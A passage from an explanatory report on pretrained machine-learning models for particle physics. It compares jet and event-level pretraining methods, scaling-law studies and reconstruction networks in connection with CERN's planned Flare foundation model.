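Here M is the number of hidden blocks, ŝ_i is the predicted description of block i, s_i is the target encoder's description of the same block, and D measures the difference between them. In the example jet, the network would no longer have to find entry 42 for particle B. It could instead predict a description that amounts to "a second energetic particle on the other side", if the target encoder has learned to record that.

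This creates a new problem called collapse, where both encoders can give the same output for every jet, making the predictions perfect even though the network has learned nothing. HEP-JEPA guards against this by not training the target encoder directly. Instead, the target encoder's parameters are a moving average of the context encoder's, so they change slowly.

The first results were modest. With the smallest set of labelled JetClass jets, HEP-JEPA reached 56.4% accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 50.5% for a network trained from scratch. (The paper gives the size of this set as both 5,000 jets and 0.05% of the dataset, which would be 50,000.) With all 100 million labels, both reached 69.8%. On a separate top-tagging dataset, HEP-JEPA reached 92.9%, compared with 93.8% for the same network pretrained with labels.

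### Comparing simulations of the same jet

Harris, Kagan and colleagues (2024) describe a fourth method, RS3L, in *Re-Simulation-based Self-Supervised Learning for Pre-Training Foundation Models*. It starts from the quarks and gluons produced in a simulated collision, then simulates the later stages more than once, varying how the quarks and gluons radiate and how the detector responds. The resulting jets contain different particles but have the same origin. The network learns to give similar outputs for versions of the same jet and dissimilar outputs for different jets.

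Methods of this kind are called contrastive. A common loss for them, which Rieck, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Learning Strategies for Jet Physics*, also use, is

L_ij = −log [ exp(s_ij/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(s_ik/τ) ]

where i and j are two versions of the same jet, s_ij is the similarity of their outputs, and the sum runs over all the other jets in the training batch, including j. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. Suppose τ is 0.5 and the batch contains two unrelated jets. If jet i has a similarity of 0.9 with its other version and 0.1 with each unrelated jet, the loss is about 0.34. If all three similarities were equal, it would be 1.10.

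Harris and colleagues tested RS3L on separating Higgs jets from quark and gluon jets. It matched the best existing taggers when training data was plentiful and beat them when there was less. It was also less sensitive to uncertainties in the simulation, because the different versions of each jet reflect some of those uncertainties and the network learns to disregard them. This training protects only against the variations that physicists include, so a flaw shared by every version would remain.

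Rieck and colleagues have since tested a variant in which the versions diverge later, when quarks and gluons turn into hadrons. They also replaced the simplified detector simulation with a more realistic one based on GEANT4. This kind of contrastive pretraining would suit Flare, because it requires simulation and CERN plans to use simulated collisions. The main drawback is the extra computation, since each collision has to go through part of the simulation at least twice.

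### Learning from simulation labels

Developers of language models turned to self-supervision because nobody could label enough text by hand. In particle physics, the simulation labels every jet automatically. The simplest way to pretrain a network is therefore to have it classify jets, with the loss

L = −log p(true class)

If the network assigns a probability of 0.8 to the correct label for a Higgs jet, the loss is about 0.22. The Particle Transformer learns by reducing this loss, and so does OmniLearned, a large pretrained jet model that also learns to generate jets.

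Labels can be much more detailed than the type of jet, such as the track origins used to train GN2 or the particle types and momenta used to train MLPF. Flare's developers could pretrain the model on any of these labels. For reconstruction, the pretraining task could then be almost the same as the final task.

The disadvantage of training with labels is that they influence what a network learns. Training a network to separate ten classes does not reward it for keeping information that is irrelevant to those classes, even if a later task needs it. Self-supervised tasks are less tied to particular categories, so they could be useful even when labels are plentiful.

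### Does self-supervision still help?

Elsharkawy, Birk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training for Simulation-Based Science*, ran a controlled comparison of the options by pretraining the same basic network on JetClass with classification, masked prediction, generation, and every combination of the three. In their generation task, which differs from OmniJet-α's, the software mixes a jet x with random noise ε to get (1 − t)x + tε, where t is between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict ε − x, and can then use its predictions to turn pure noise into a new jet.

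They fine-tuned each network on a separate top-tagging dataset. The table shows the rejection of quark and gluon jets at 30% efficiency for their largest network, which has 51 million parameters.

| Pretraining | 1,000 labelled jets | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 219 | 807 | 1,589 |
| Generation | 7 | 323 | 731 | 1,520 |
| Masked prediction | 12 | 24 | 1,659 | 2,399 |
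| Classification | 662 | 1,121 | 2,038 | 3,074 |
| Classification and masked prediction | 438 | 1,175 | 2,082 | 2,832 |

Classification was the best single pretraining task throughout. With all 1.2 million labelled jets, it nearly doubled the rejection compared with no pretraining. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because a smaller network with 7 million parameters reached a rejection of 2,091 without pretraining. Generation alone did not help much at any size.

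Elsharkawy and colleagues conclude that adding masked prediction to classification is especially useful when labelled jets are scarce, but their results suggest that the benefit shrinks as networks grow. With 10,000 labelled jets, adding masked prediction doubled the rejection of the smallest network, which has about 100,000 parameters. It raised rejection by 62% for the 7-million-parameter network and by only 5% for the largest one. Three sizes are too few to predict the effect in a network thousands of times larger, but they give no reason to expect a big gain for Flare.

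The top-tagging test also favours classification pretraining, because the JetClass classes include both top-quark jets and quark and gluon jets. But when the later task was to generate jets from another dataset, the 7-million-parameter network produced less realistic jets after classification pretraining than without any pretraining. On one measure of whether a jet has two separate cores, its error was 0.036 after classification pretraining, compared with 0.020 without pretraining. When pretraining combined classification with generation, the error fell to 0.011.

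More pretraining did not always help either. The largest network's top-tagging rejection fell from 3,106 after 100,000 steps of classification pretraining to 2,657 after 137,000, even though the network was still improving at the pretraining task. Each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run, so the results fluctuate. Even so, Flare's developers would be wise to test it on real tasks during pretraining instead of relying on the pretraining loss.

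In *SuperJEPA*, Rankin and Tsoi (2026) tested more directly whether self-supervision adds anything to labels. They compared a network trained only to classify jets with one trained at the same time to classify jets and to predict representations of the jets' hidden parts. Their version of JEPA uses a single encoder and prevents collapse with a penalty that keeps the encoder's outputs spread out.

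Both networks were first pretrained on 4 million jets from four JetClass classes, then frozen and tested on all ten. The biggest gains came in classes the networks had not seen. For top quarks that decay to a lepton, the rejection at 90% efficiency was 227 for the network trained only on labels and 384 for the other. But this test used only the encoder's summary of each jet. When a more capable classifier also used the outputs for individual particles, both networks did much better and the gap between them was small, with rejections of 1,779 and 1,932. The network trained only on labels had therefore kept most of the useful information in its particle outputs but not in its summary.

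The gains were smaller still when pretraining covered all ten classes and 20 million jets. The rejection at 50% efficiency rose by 7% for Higgs bosons that decay to b quarks and by 9% for top quarks that decay to three quarks. After fine-tuning on the separate top-tagging dataset, the two networks performed about equally well, with rejections of 471 and 474. The combined method took twice as many training steps.

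In tests with a small network, Rankin and Tsoi found that hiding particles at random instead of in whole clusters reduced the rejection by 5–23% on JetClass and by at least 25% in top tagging. This is probably because a particle with visible neighbours is easy to guess, while the network has to learn the structure of the whole jet to fill in a missing cluster. Giving the labels less influence, by reducing the weight of the classification loss to a tenth, also made most results worse, though it often helped on a dataset of jets with different momenta from those in pretraining.

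This evidence favours pretraining a simulation-only model on classification and other labelled tasks, possibly with self-supervision added. But nearly all of it comes from jet tagging, and 20 million jets is a small sample compared with the billions of collisions planned for Flare. Self-supervision would become much more important if CERN also used recorded collisions, which have no labels. Rankin and Tsoi note that their method could include recorded jets by leaving out the classification loss for them.

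## What have pretrained jet models achieved?

Flare's first phase is supposed to produce a jet-level model. The best guide to what such a model could do is OmniLearned, which researchers in the United States and Japan pretrained on more than a billion jets.

Vinicius Mikuni and Benjamin Nachman had earlier built OmniLearn, a network with about 2 million parameters, and pretrained it on JetClass. *A Method to Simultaneously Facilitate All Jet Physics Tasks* (2025) reports that OmniLearn learned faster or performed better than networks without pretraining on eight other datasets. Mikuni and Nachman suspect that such a small network was enough because its pretraining was similar to the later tasks.

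### How OmniLearned works

Bhimji, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *OmniLearned*, kept the basic design but made the network larger and gave it ten times as many jets. It processes a jet in four steps:

1. It takes up to 150 particles, each with its energy, transverse momentum and direction relative to the jet. If a dataset also includes particle types or track displacements, small additional networks feed these in.
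2. An attention layer compares each particle with its ten nearest neighbours.
3. A stack of transformer layers compares all the particles with each other. As in the Particle Transformer, the network also receives physical quantities for each pair, such as their invariant mass.
4. Five extra tokens collect information about the whole jet. One output network uses them to classify the jet, and another uses the particles to generate new jets.

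The training minimises the sum of three errors:

L = CE(y, p) + |u − û|² + α² CE(y, p′)

CE is the usual classification loss, which compares a prediction with the correct label y. The first term applies it to p, the network's prediction for the original jet. The second term is the error in the noise-mixing task that Elsharkawy and colleagues also used for generation, where u is the correct answer and û is the network's prediction. The third term makes the network classify the noisy jet too, with prediction p′. α is the share of the original jet in the mixture, so at half noise the third term's weight is only 0.25.

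The training set combines seven public datasets:

| Dataset | Training jets |
|---|---|
| CMS simulation of ordinary jets | 239 million |
| JetClass2, an extension of JetClass with 188 more classes | 200 million |
| ATLAS simulation of top-quark and ordinary jets | 178 million |
| CMS simulation of hypothetical new particles | 174 million |
| Aspen Open Jets, recorded by CMS | 125 million |
| JetClass | 100 million |
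| Simulated electron–proton collisions from the H1 experiment | 42 million |

The recorded jets have no labels, so the network learns to recognise which dataset they came from. Bhimji and colleagues trained three versions, with about 3 million, 58 million and 423 million parameters, each for three passes through the whole collection.

### Higher final accuracy

Pretraining can improve a model's final accuracy, reduce the number of labelled jets it needs, or shorten its later training, but these gains don't always occur together. The table shows how pretraining affects final background rejection for the two smaller versions of OmniLearned. Rejection is measured at 30% efficiency for top and quark tagging, and at 70% for b tagging.

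| Task | Labelled jets | Parameters | From scratch | Pretrained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks against ordinary jets | 1.2 million | 3 million | 2,167 | 2,637 | 22% |
| | | 58 million | 1,861 | 3,208 | 72% |
| Quarks against gluons | 1.6 million | 3 million | 104 | 108 | 3% |
| | | 58 million | 104 | 111 | 7% |
| b jets against light jets | 168 million | 3 million | 1,512 | 1,726 | 14% |
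| | | 58 million | 1,772 | 1,853 | 5% |
| b jets against c jets | 168 million | 3 million | 55.7 | 61.4 | 10% |
| | | 58 million | 63.6 | 66.5 | 5% |

Without pretraining, the larger network did worse than the smaller one at top tagging, probably because 1.2 million jets were too few to train it well. Pretraining solved this problem. The largest version of OmniLearned did better still, with a rejection of 3,486, but Bhimji and colleagues give no result for a network of that size trained from scratch. The pretraining data contained many top-quark jets, so this is a favourable test, although the detector and momentum range were different.

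The b-tagging test is closer to how ATLAS would use such a model, because it used a detailed simulation of the ATLAS detector and far more labelled jets. The larger network gained less from pretraining than the smaller one, and its rejection of tau jets did not improve. Even without pretraining, the larger network beat the smaller pretrained one.

Bhimji and colleagues also compared these networks with a version of GN2, the current ATLAS tagger, trained on the same data. GN2 had a light-jet rejection of 1,097. The 58-million-parameter network was 62% better even without pretraining, so most of its improvement over GN2 came from its size and design. A jet-level Flare would probably add little accuracy on tasks where an experiment already has hundreds of millions of labelled jets.

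### Fewer labelled jets

Pretraining helps much more when labelled jets are scarce. Mikuni reports in *Foundational Models for AD* that OmniLearn matched the best existing results on a detailed ATLAS simulation with only 10% of the training data. OmniLearn had been pretrained on JetClass, which uses a detector simulation that needs much less computation, so what it learned carried over between the two kinds of simulation.

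Pretraining helps less as the number of labelled jets grows. Leigh and colleagues found that it cut the number of labelled jets needed by about 99% when only 10,000 were available. With 100 million, it added at most one percentage point of accuracy in their study and gave HEP-JEPA no improvement.

Physicists can label simulated jets automatically, but detailed simulation takes a lot of computing, so they are usually short of detailed simulations rather than labels. A pretrained model would therefore be most useful for specialised tasks, such as searching for one hypothetical particle, where an experiment may not want to simulate hundreds of millions of jets.

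### Faster fine-tuning

Pretraining can save time even when it hardly improves accuracy. In the b-tagging test, the pretrained 58-million-parameter network needed less than half as many training updates as the same network trained from scratch. Bhimji and colleagues describe its fine-tuning as 50% faster.

This doesn't include the pretraining itself, during which the network processed more than three billion jets. Pretraining saves computing overall only if physicists reuse the model for enough tasks. Each fine-tuning update of the 58-million-parameter network also takes roughly 20 times as much computing as one of the 3-million-parameter network, so the larger network still uses more computing even if it needs half as many updates. Bhimji and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller versions are more efficient.

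### Use by the experiments

It is unclear whether any experiment has used a pretrained jet model in a published physics analysis. Bhimji and colleagues, who developed OmniLearned, demonstrated it on recorded jets by searching public CMS data for top quarks as if they were unknown particles. Their b-tagging results come from simulation, and ATLAS was still using GN2 in July 2026.

### Do larger jet models keep improving?

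The largest version of OmniLearned is still about 400 times smaller than GPT-3. To estimate what more size would bring, researchers train many networks of different sizes on different numbers of jets and fit a formula called a scaling law:

L = L_∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training jets. The second term is the error from the network's limited size, and the third is the error from limited data. L_∞ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the two errors shrink as N and D grow.

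Vigl, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging*, fitted this formula to networks trained on JetClass and got

L = 0.32 + 11.27/N^0.44 + 7.22/D^0.22

For a network with 100 million parameters trained on 100 million jets, the three terms are 0.32, 0.003 and 0.13. Enlarging the network to the size of GPT-3 would therefore lower the loss by at most 0.003, while using 100 times as many jets would lower it by 0.08. This is a long extrapolation, but the error from network size is so small that even a large mistake in the exponent would not change the conclusion for this dataset.

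In *Predict before you train* (2026), Uslu, Nachman and Ré tested whether such formulas can predict the performance of larger models. They fitted one to small transformers trained on the OmniLearned data, then trained five larger ones using up to 113 times as much compute. The formula predicted the loss of all five to within 1%.

Performance improved steadily but slowly with model size. Going from 16 million to 397 million parameters raised top-tagging rejection at 50% efficiency from 616 to 651, and quark–gluon rejection from 42.8 to 43.5. According to the paper's fit, an infinitely large network trained on the same jets would have a loss only about 3% lower than the largest model's. Training on ten times as many jets would reduce the part of the loss that depends on dataset size by only 13%, but that part accounts for nearly all of the loss.

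A much smaller model can do as well on one of these tests. The Particle Transformer, with 2.1 million parameters, reached a top-tagging rejection of 691 after pretraining on JetClass. The largest OmniLearned model, with 200 times as many parameters and ten times as many pretraining jets, reached 688. It was clearly better only at the stricter 30% efficiency setting, where its rejection was 3,486, against 2,766 for the Particle Transformer.

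By contrast, ATLAS found no sign of saturation in b tagging when it trained an 86-million-parameter network on 7.7 billion jets. If the trend holds, CERN expects performance to keep improving even with 100 billion or a trillion jets. Vigl and colleagues suggest that simplified data such as JetClass may run out of useful detail sooner than the full ATLAS simulation, which may partly explain the difference.

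#### How large should a jet model be?

Researchers also disagree on how to divide extra computing between a larger network and more jets. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) revisits the question with a public ATLAS collection of about 11 billion simulated jets. The table shows what each study recommends for a tenfold increase in computing.

| Study | Increase in parameters | Increase in jets |
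|---|---|---|
| ATLAS b-tagging study | 1.3 times | 7.9 times |
| Uslu and colleagues | 1.6 times | 6.2 times |
| Vigl and colleagues | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |
| *How to scale your HEP ML models* | 3.1–3.5 times | 2.8–3.2 times |

The last result is close to the usual finding for language models. It may be the most reliable for b tagging, because the researchers retuned the training settings as the networks and datasets grew. If the settings suit only one size, poor tuning at other sizes can look like a real limit. The researchers also found that a few hundred million jets are barely enough to see the long-term trend, which casts some doubt on extrapolations from JetClass.

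Even this result does not support training a jet model as large as GPT-3 on the amount of data planned for Flare. A common rule for language models is 20 training tokens per parameter, or 3.5 trillion tokens for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. That is within the range of 1–10 trillion that Pierini gave Duncombe, but jets seem to need far more tokens per parameter. The 7.7 billion jets in the ATLAS study contain about 330 billion particles, or nearly 4,000 per parameter, and *How to scale your HEP ML models* still treats the network as oversized for that much data.

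At the same ratio, 10 trillion tokens would be enough for a network of about 2.6 billion parameters, and a network the size of GPT-3 would need almost 700 trillion. This is a rough estimate from one task, and Pierini's range probably describes the later event-level model. Still, the estimate agrees with CERN's expectation that 100 billion to a trillion jets would require models with several billion parameters.

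Training repeatedly on the same jets helps only up to a point. *How to scale your HEP ML models* finds that for a network much too large for its dataset, repetition helps at most about as much as having four times as many jets. Wahid Bhimji told Berkeley Lab that training data, not computing power, currently limits models like OmniLearned.

Training on a broader range of tasks could justify a larger network. When the ATLAS-style tagger also had to identify track origins and shared vertices, the best use of a given amount of computing shifted towards more parameters and fewer jets, and the tagger classified jets better for the same computing. More varied pretraining data may instead make smaller networks sufficient. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) reports that pretraining on jets from many processes, including hypothetical particles, let smaller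 networks reach the same loss, whereas pretraining only on ordinary jets made little difference.

Most of these results concern classification. For generating jets, *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) reports clear gains from larger versions of OmniJet-α, but inconclusive results for larger datasets.

### Is there a limit to how well jets can be told apart?

Two kinds of jet can produce exactly the same particles, and no tagger can then tell them apart. Suppose that a detector could distinguish only three patterns:

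| Pattern | Share of top-quark jets | Share of ordinary jets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| Y | 30% | 9% | 3.3 |
| Z | 20% | 90% | 0.2 |

A tagger that accepts only pattern X has an efficiency of 50% and a rejection of 100. No other tagger can have a higher rejection at that efficiency, because any jet it accepted in place of an X jet would be more likely to be background. In general, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible tagger ranks jets by the likelihood ratio p(x | top)/p(x | ordinary), where x is everything measured about the jet.

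Nobody can calculate these probabilities for real jets, which have far too many possible patterns. *The Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging* (2024) instead used artificial jets, produced by GPT-style models trained to generate top-quark jets and ordinary jets. These models assign a known probability to every jet they generate, so the researchers could calculate how well the best possible tagger would perform on the artificial jets and compare it with a trained one. The trained tagger fell far short, which suggested that taggers could still improve a lot.

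Pang, Faroughy and colleagues (2025), in *SURFing to the Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, found that this gap was probably an artefact. The best possible rejection appeared to be more than ten times that of existing taggers when they estimated it with an improved GPT-style model, but within a factor of two when they used a different type of generator, which does not divide particle momenta into bins. To check which was right, they trained the GPT-style model on jets from the second generator, for which they already knew the limit, and found that the resulting estimate was far too high.

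The second generator was also imperfect, since a classifier could tell its top-quark jets from the original ones with a score of 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. The generator might have blurred some real differences between top-quark jets and the other kind, in which case the true limit would be higher than the estimate based on it.

Koller and Reyes-González (2026) have since applied the GPT-style method to other jets in *The fundamental limit of jet tagging*. The gap between taggers and the estimated limit remained large for top quarks but nearly closed in some cases for W bosons, Z bosons and Higgs bosons that decay to gluons. They caution that the estimates depend on the quality of the generator. But if GPT-style models tend to exaggerate the limit, a small gap is fairly good evidence that taggers for these jets are close to the true limit.

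These limits apply only to the tagger's inputs, which in all three studies were each particle's momentum and direction. Richer inputs can raise them. When Vigl and colleagues also gave their networks particle types and track displacements, the estimated minimum loss fell from 0.74 to 0.33. Increasing the number of particles per jet from 40 to 128 lowered it only to 0.32. *How to scale your HEP ML models* finds that adding electrons, muons and neutral particles to the tracks improves b tagging at every computing budget.

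A jet-level version of Flare that used the same reconstructed particles as existing taggers would face the same limits, however large it was. To exceed those limits, it would need information that those taggers don't receive, such as hits that weren't assigned to a track.

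## Can one model represent a whole collision?

After building the jet-level model, the team wants to extend Flare to everything the detector records in an event. Physicists have already pretrained smaller models on whole events, with good results, but most of these start from particles or jets that other software has reconstructed.

### Why an event is harder than a jet

A jet usually has tens of particles, whereas an event has thousands of tracks and clusters. At the HL-LHC, each event will have hundreds of thousands of hits.

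A whole collision also has more varied contents than a single jet. The model has to combine jets, electrons, muons and photons with any missing momentum. Unlike a jet tagger, it has to work out which of these share an origin, even when they are on opposite sides of the detector. For example, if two top quarks each decay to three quarks and leave six jets, there are 6! = 720 ways to match the jets to the quarks. Swapping the two jets from either W boson makes no difference, and neither does swapping the two top quarks, which leaves 720/(2 × 2 × 2) = 90 distinct possibilities.

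Pile-up is also a bigger problem. In the last run, about 60 collisions overlapped in each crossing, so most of the particles in an event came from collisions other than the one of interest. A model pretrained to predict hidden particles would mostly be trained to predict pile-up particles unless its designers removed them or gave them less weight.

The collisions that interest physicists are rare. Only about one proton collision in a billion produces a Higgs boson, so if Flare's training set contained two billion collisions in their natural proportions, only about two would produce one. The team will therefore have to choose which rare processes to include and simulate them far more often than they occur. Physicists who use the model will have to correct for the artificial proportions.

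### Finished objects or detector signals?

Only a signal-level model, which starts from detector measurements such as hits and energy deposits, could replace reconstruction. An object-level model depends on reconstruction, because its inputs are reconstructed objects such as jets and muons.

Object-level models can still improve later steps. PanopTag, the network Qureshi proposed for tagging all the jets in an event together, first processes every reconstructed particle. It then uses each jet's momentum to select the information relevant to that jet. But if the tracking software lost a pion's track, PanopTag would have no access to the hits the pion left in the detector.

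CERN wants Flare to reconstruct collisions, which suggests a signal-level model. Finished objects, such as jets and leptons, are also an unlikely input because Pierini estimates 1–10 trillion tokens. An event has perhaps a dozen of these objects, so even several billion events would supply only tens of billions of tokens. Individual particles, or tracks and clusters, would fit the estimate better.

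### EveNet: a model of finished events

The most thoroughly tested event-level model is EveNet. Its developers posted a first version of the paper, *EveNet*, in January 2026, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in October. *Foundation model for particle collision data analysis* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer with about 19 million parameters in its shared part. GPT-3 has roughly 9,000 times as many.

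EveNet takes already reconstructed objects as input. Each token is a jet, an electron or a muon, with its momentum, its charge and the results of tagging or lepton identification. A jet of 40 particles becomes a single token. EveNet therefore depends on tracking, particle flow and a tagger, and could not replace any of them.

#### Pretraining

Hsu and colleagues simulated about 3 billion collisions and kept the roughly 500 million that passed basic selections. The collisions covered ten types of process, from ordinary jets to Higgs bosons that decay to W bosons, with similar numbers of events for most types. For example, the training set has 70 million events with a pair of top quarks and 62 million with a pair of top quarks and a W boson, although the LHC produces the second kind roughly a thousand times less often. The simulation used a simplified, generic detector and did not include pile-up.

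The pretraining had two stages. In the first, the software added noise to some of the objects in each event, and the network learned to restore them from the rest. The share of noisy objects rose from 30% to 100%, so by the end the network was generating whole events. The second stage kept this task and added two that use simulation labels: naming the process, and working out the momenta of neutrinos, which the detector cannot see. The combined loss was

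L = |v − v̂|² + |w − ŵ|² + α² CE(y, p)

The first term is the error in restoring visible objects, where v is the correct answer and v̂ is the network's prediction. The second is the same error for neutrinos. The third is the classification loss, where y is the true process, p is the prediction and α is the share of the original event left after adding noise, as in OmniLearned.

Hsu and colleagues then fine-tuned EveNet for four tasks. For each task, they compared it with an identical network trained from scratch and with at least one established method or published result.

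#### Searching for a heavy particle

The first task was to find a hypothetical particle X that decays to a Higgs boson and another new particle, Y. Physicists don't know the masses of X and Y, so they have to search across many combinations of masses, with few simulated events for each. Hsu and colleagues used 121 combinations, each with 1,000 to 10,000 signal events for training and testing.

They measured performance by how much a selection improves the search's sensitivity:

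SIC = ε_S/√ε_B

The significance-improvement characteristic (SIC) is ε_S/√ε_B, where ε_S is the fraction of signal events kept and ε_B is the fraction of background events kept. A selection that keeps 40% of the signal and 1% of the background has an SIC of 0.4/√0.01 = 4.

On average, EveNet's best SIC was about 50% higher than the SIC of the network trained from scratch and 20% higher than that of XGBoost, a standard program for boosted decision trees. It was 10% higher than that of TabPFN, a foundation model for tables of data. A 10% gain in sensitivity is equivalent to about 20% more collisions. XGBoost and TabPFN relied on quantities that physicists had designed for this search, while EveNet used the basic properties of each object.

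This test was harder than the pretraining because EveNet had never processed events containing X and because the events came from CMS's detailed detector simulation, with pile-up. Some of what EveNet had learned from the generic detector therefore carried over to a realistic simulation of CMS.

#### Finding a known particle in real data

The second task was to rediscover the upsilon, a particle made of a b quark and its antiquark, in real collisions that CMS recorded in 2016 and later released to the public. The upsilons in question decay to two muons inside a jet. They are hard to spot because ordinary jets also contain muons.

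Hsu and colleagues trained EveNet on 10,640 muon pairs with masses just below or above the upsilon's. EveNet then generated the pairs expected from background alone at the upsilon mass, and a boosted decision tree compared them with the recorded pairs. The signal's significance was 7.6 standard deviations, compared with 6.4 in an earlier published analysis. Particle physicists normally require five to claim a discovery. Without pretraining, the significance was only 1.5, probably because 10,640 pairs were too few to learn from. The method found no signal in same-charge muon pairs, which an upsilon cannot produce.

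This is good evidence that pretraining on simulation can help with real data, but the test used only a small part of each event. EveNet generated two muons, with five properties each, and two quantities describing the whole event. The test also provides little evidence of how EveNet would handle a full event with many real jets.

#### An unusual Higgs decay

In the third task, a Higgs boson decays to two hypothetical light particles, each of which decays to two b quarks. EveNet reached an SIC of 4.1, compared with 1.6 when trained from scratch and 1.4 for SPANet, a transformer designed to classify events and match jets to the particles that produced them. The gain over training from scratch is equivalent to having 6.6 times as much data. With only 10,000 training events, EveNet reached 1.7, which is higher than either of the others reached with 300,000.

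The conditions were favourable, though. The events had no pile-up and came from the same simplified type of simulation as the pretraining data. All the networks had about 20 million parameters, which may have been too many for SPANet and the network trained from scratch to learn well from so few events.

Adding the task of matching jets to their parent particles during training helped the network trained from scratch but made less difference to EveNet, which had probably already learned much of the relevant structure.

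#### Measuring entangled top quarks

The last task was a precision measurement. When two top quarks each decay to a b quark, a lepton and a neutrino, the directions of the leptons carry information about whether the quarks' spins were entangled. Physicists combine measured spin correlations C along three perpendicular axes, k, r and n, into

Δ = |C_kk + C_rr| − C_nn − 1

A positive Δ means entanglement. Calculating Δ requires the momenta of both top quarks, but the two neutrinos escape, and the detector gives only their combined transverse momentum. EveNet estimates each neutrino's momentum and matches the leptons and b jets to the right top quarks.

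With the most training data, EveNet measured Δ with a statistical uncertainty of 3.33%, compared with 5.26% in an earlier simulation study. The same network without pretraining reached about 3.5%, so most of the improvement came from the network's design. Pretraining helped more with about 15,000 training events, where it reduced the uncertainty from 5.58% to 3.88%. Pretraining with only the first stage gave 6.20%, which was worse than no pretraining, so the improvement depended on the simulation labels in the second stage.

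As with the jet models, pretraining helps EveNet most when a task has little data of its own. Pretraining also made the results less sensitive to small errors in jet energies. Hsu and colleagues note that nothing forces EveNet's outputs to agree. It might, for example, classify an event as one process but match its jets in a way that fits another. An event-level Flare would have the same problem unless its developers trained it to give consistent answers. EveNet's weights, code and pretraining data are public, so other physicists can check these results and use the model as a baseline for Flare.

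### A reconstruction network as a foundation model

*Machine-learned particle flow as a foundation model for collider physics* (Mokhtar, Pata and colleagues, 2026) found that MLPF, a reconstruction network, can also serve as a foundation model. MLPF turns tracks and calorimeter clusters into a list of particles. Just before its final output, the network computes 2,048 numbers for each particle. The software normally discards these numbers and keeps only the particle's type, energy and momentum.

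Mokhtar and colleagues kept the numbers and used them for three new tasks without retraining MLPF. They first compressed them to 128 with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the combinations of numbers that vary most. They then added these 128 numbers to the usual description of each particle and trained a separate small network for each task:

- identifying b jets, c jets and light jets
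- correcting the measured energy of a jet
- estimating the event's missing momentum, which neutrinos carry away

The table's last column comes from a single linear layer, which can only multiply its inputs by fixed weights and add them up. The jet-energy row shows the spread in the ratio of measured to true energy, given as the width of the middle half of the distribution.

| Measure | Usual inputs | Usual inputs and MLPF's numbers | MLPF's numbers only | Linear layer with MLPF's numbers |
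|---|---|---|---|---|
| b jets found, with 1% of light jets mistagged | 88% | about 91% | 83% | 74% |
| b jets found, with 1% of c jets mistagged | 66% | about 72% | 60% | 47% |
| Spread in jet energy | 5.7% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.9% |
| Error in missing transverse momentum | (baseline) | 15–20% smaller | about 12% smaller | 2–5% smaller |

Nobody had trained MLPF to identify b jets, but its internal numbers still separated them fairly well from other jets. The largest gain was in estimating missing momentum, where a linear layer with 129 parameters outperformed a conventional network with 4,564. This layer gave charged hadrons the most weight and neutral hadrons the least, which suggests that MLPF's numbers include information about how reliably it measured each particle.

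#### Where the gains come from

The extra inputs also made the small networks larger, so Mokhtar and colleagues tested equally large networks with only the usual inputs. These did no better than the original ones. More training data did not close the gap either. For missing momentum, a network trained on 50,000 events with MLPF's numbers beat one trained on 350,000 events without them. Reconstruction therefore seems to discard useful information that later networks can't recover from the particle list.

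Some of this information concerns neutral particles. When Mokhtar and colleagues removed MLPF's numbers for neutral particles, the separation of b jets from c jets worsened most. A b hadron usually decays to a c hadron, which then decays again, and each step can produce neutral particles. They suspect that MLPF records the overall pattern of these particles' energy deposits, while the ordinary particle list describes each particle separately.

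This supports CERN's main argument for Flare, that a model can benefit from learning across several steps of the chain. It also suggests that CMS could get this benefit without first building a much larger model. CMS has already built MLPF into its software, so it could try passing MLPF's internal numbers to its taggers. CMS would have to store 128 extra numbers for each particle, or run MLPF again whenever physicists needed them.

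#### The conditions

These results come from much cleaner events than the LHC's. Mokhtar and colleagues simulated electrons and positrons colliding to produce pairs of top quarks in CLD, a detector proposed for a future collider. The events had no pile-up and averaged only about 140 tracks and clusters, compared with 5,000 in CMS. They took the position of the primary vertex from the simulation and added a small random error, instead of reconstructing it. The jet comparison used ParticleNet, which CMS has since improved on with transformers. Mokhtar and colleagues say the missing-momentum result still needs a test with the LHC's pile-up.

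The study shows that one network can support both reconstruction and later analysis. MLPF starts from tracks and clusters, so the study does not show that a network can do this from the detector's original signals.

### Models that start closer to the detector

A few groups are pretraining models on lower-level signals. *FM4NPP* (2025) describes a model pretrained on simulated points from the tracking chamber of sPHENIX, a detector at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States. The model therefore starts before track finding but covers only one part of the detector.

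Researchers have also made progress with neutrino detectors, where a single energetic neutrino can produce dense, overlapping signals. In *Towards foundation-style models for energy-frontier heterogeneous neutrino detectors*, Alonso-Monsalve, Cufino and colleagues (2026) divided simulated detectors into small three-dimensional cells. They pretrained a transformer to fill in hidden cells and to work out which particle caused each signal. With about 1,000 labelled events, it matched a network trained from scratch on ten times as many at identifying the type of neutrino. They call the model "foundation-style" because they do not consider it a finished general-purpose model.

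*Generalist Particle Physics Model* (Murnane, 2026) presents a design for colliders that handles seven types of data, including tracks, the energies of individual calorimeter cells and reconstructed particles. It converts them all to codebook entries, so one network can take in some types and produce others. Producing particles from tracks and cells would amount to reconstruction. Murnane trained the model on 100 million jets in a simplified detector, so it does not yet cover whole events.

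*Building foundation models with low-level collision data in particle physics* (Saha, 2026) uses a detailed simulation of a detector design that anyone can download. Its models separate known processes from hypothetical ones, using either tracking information alone or several types of signal. CERN has set Flare the harder task of producing a list of particles, which Saha's models don't have to do.

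None of these models reconstructs complete LHC events from all the detector's signals. Doing so would be the most original part of Flare, but it also has the least evidence to support it.

### Pretraining on recorded heavy-ion collisions

The LHC also collides lead nuclei, each containing about 200 protons and neutrons. A single collision can produce thousands of particles, so lead collisions are a useful test of whether a model can handle very crowded events.

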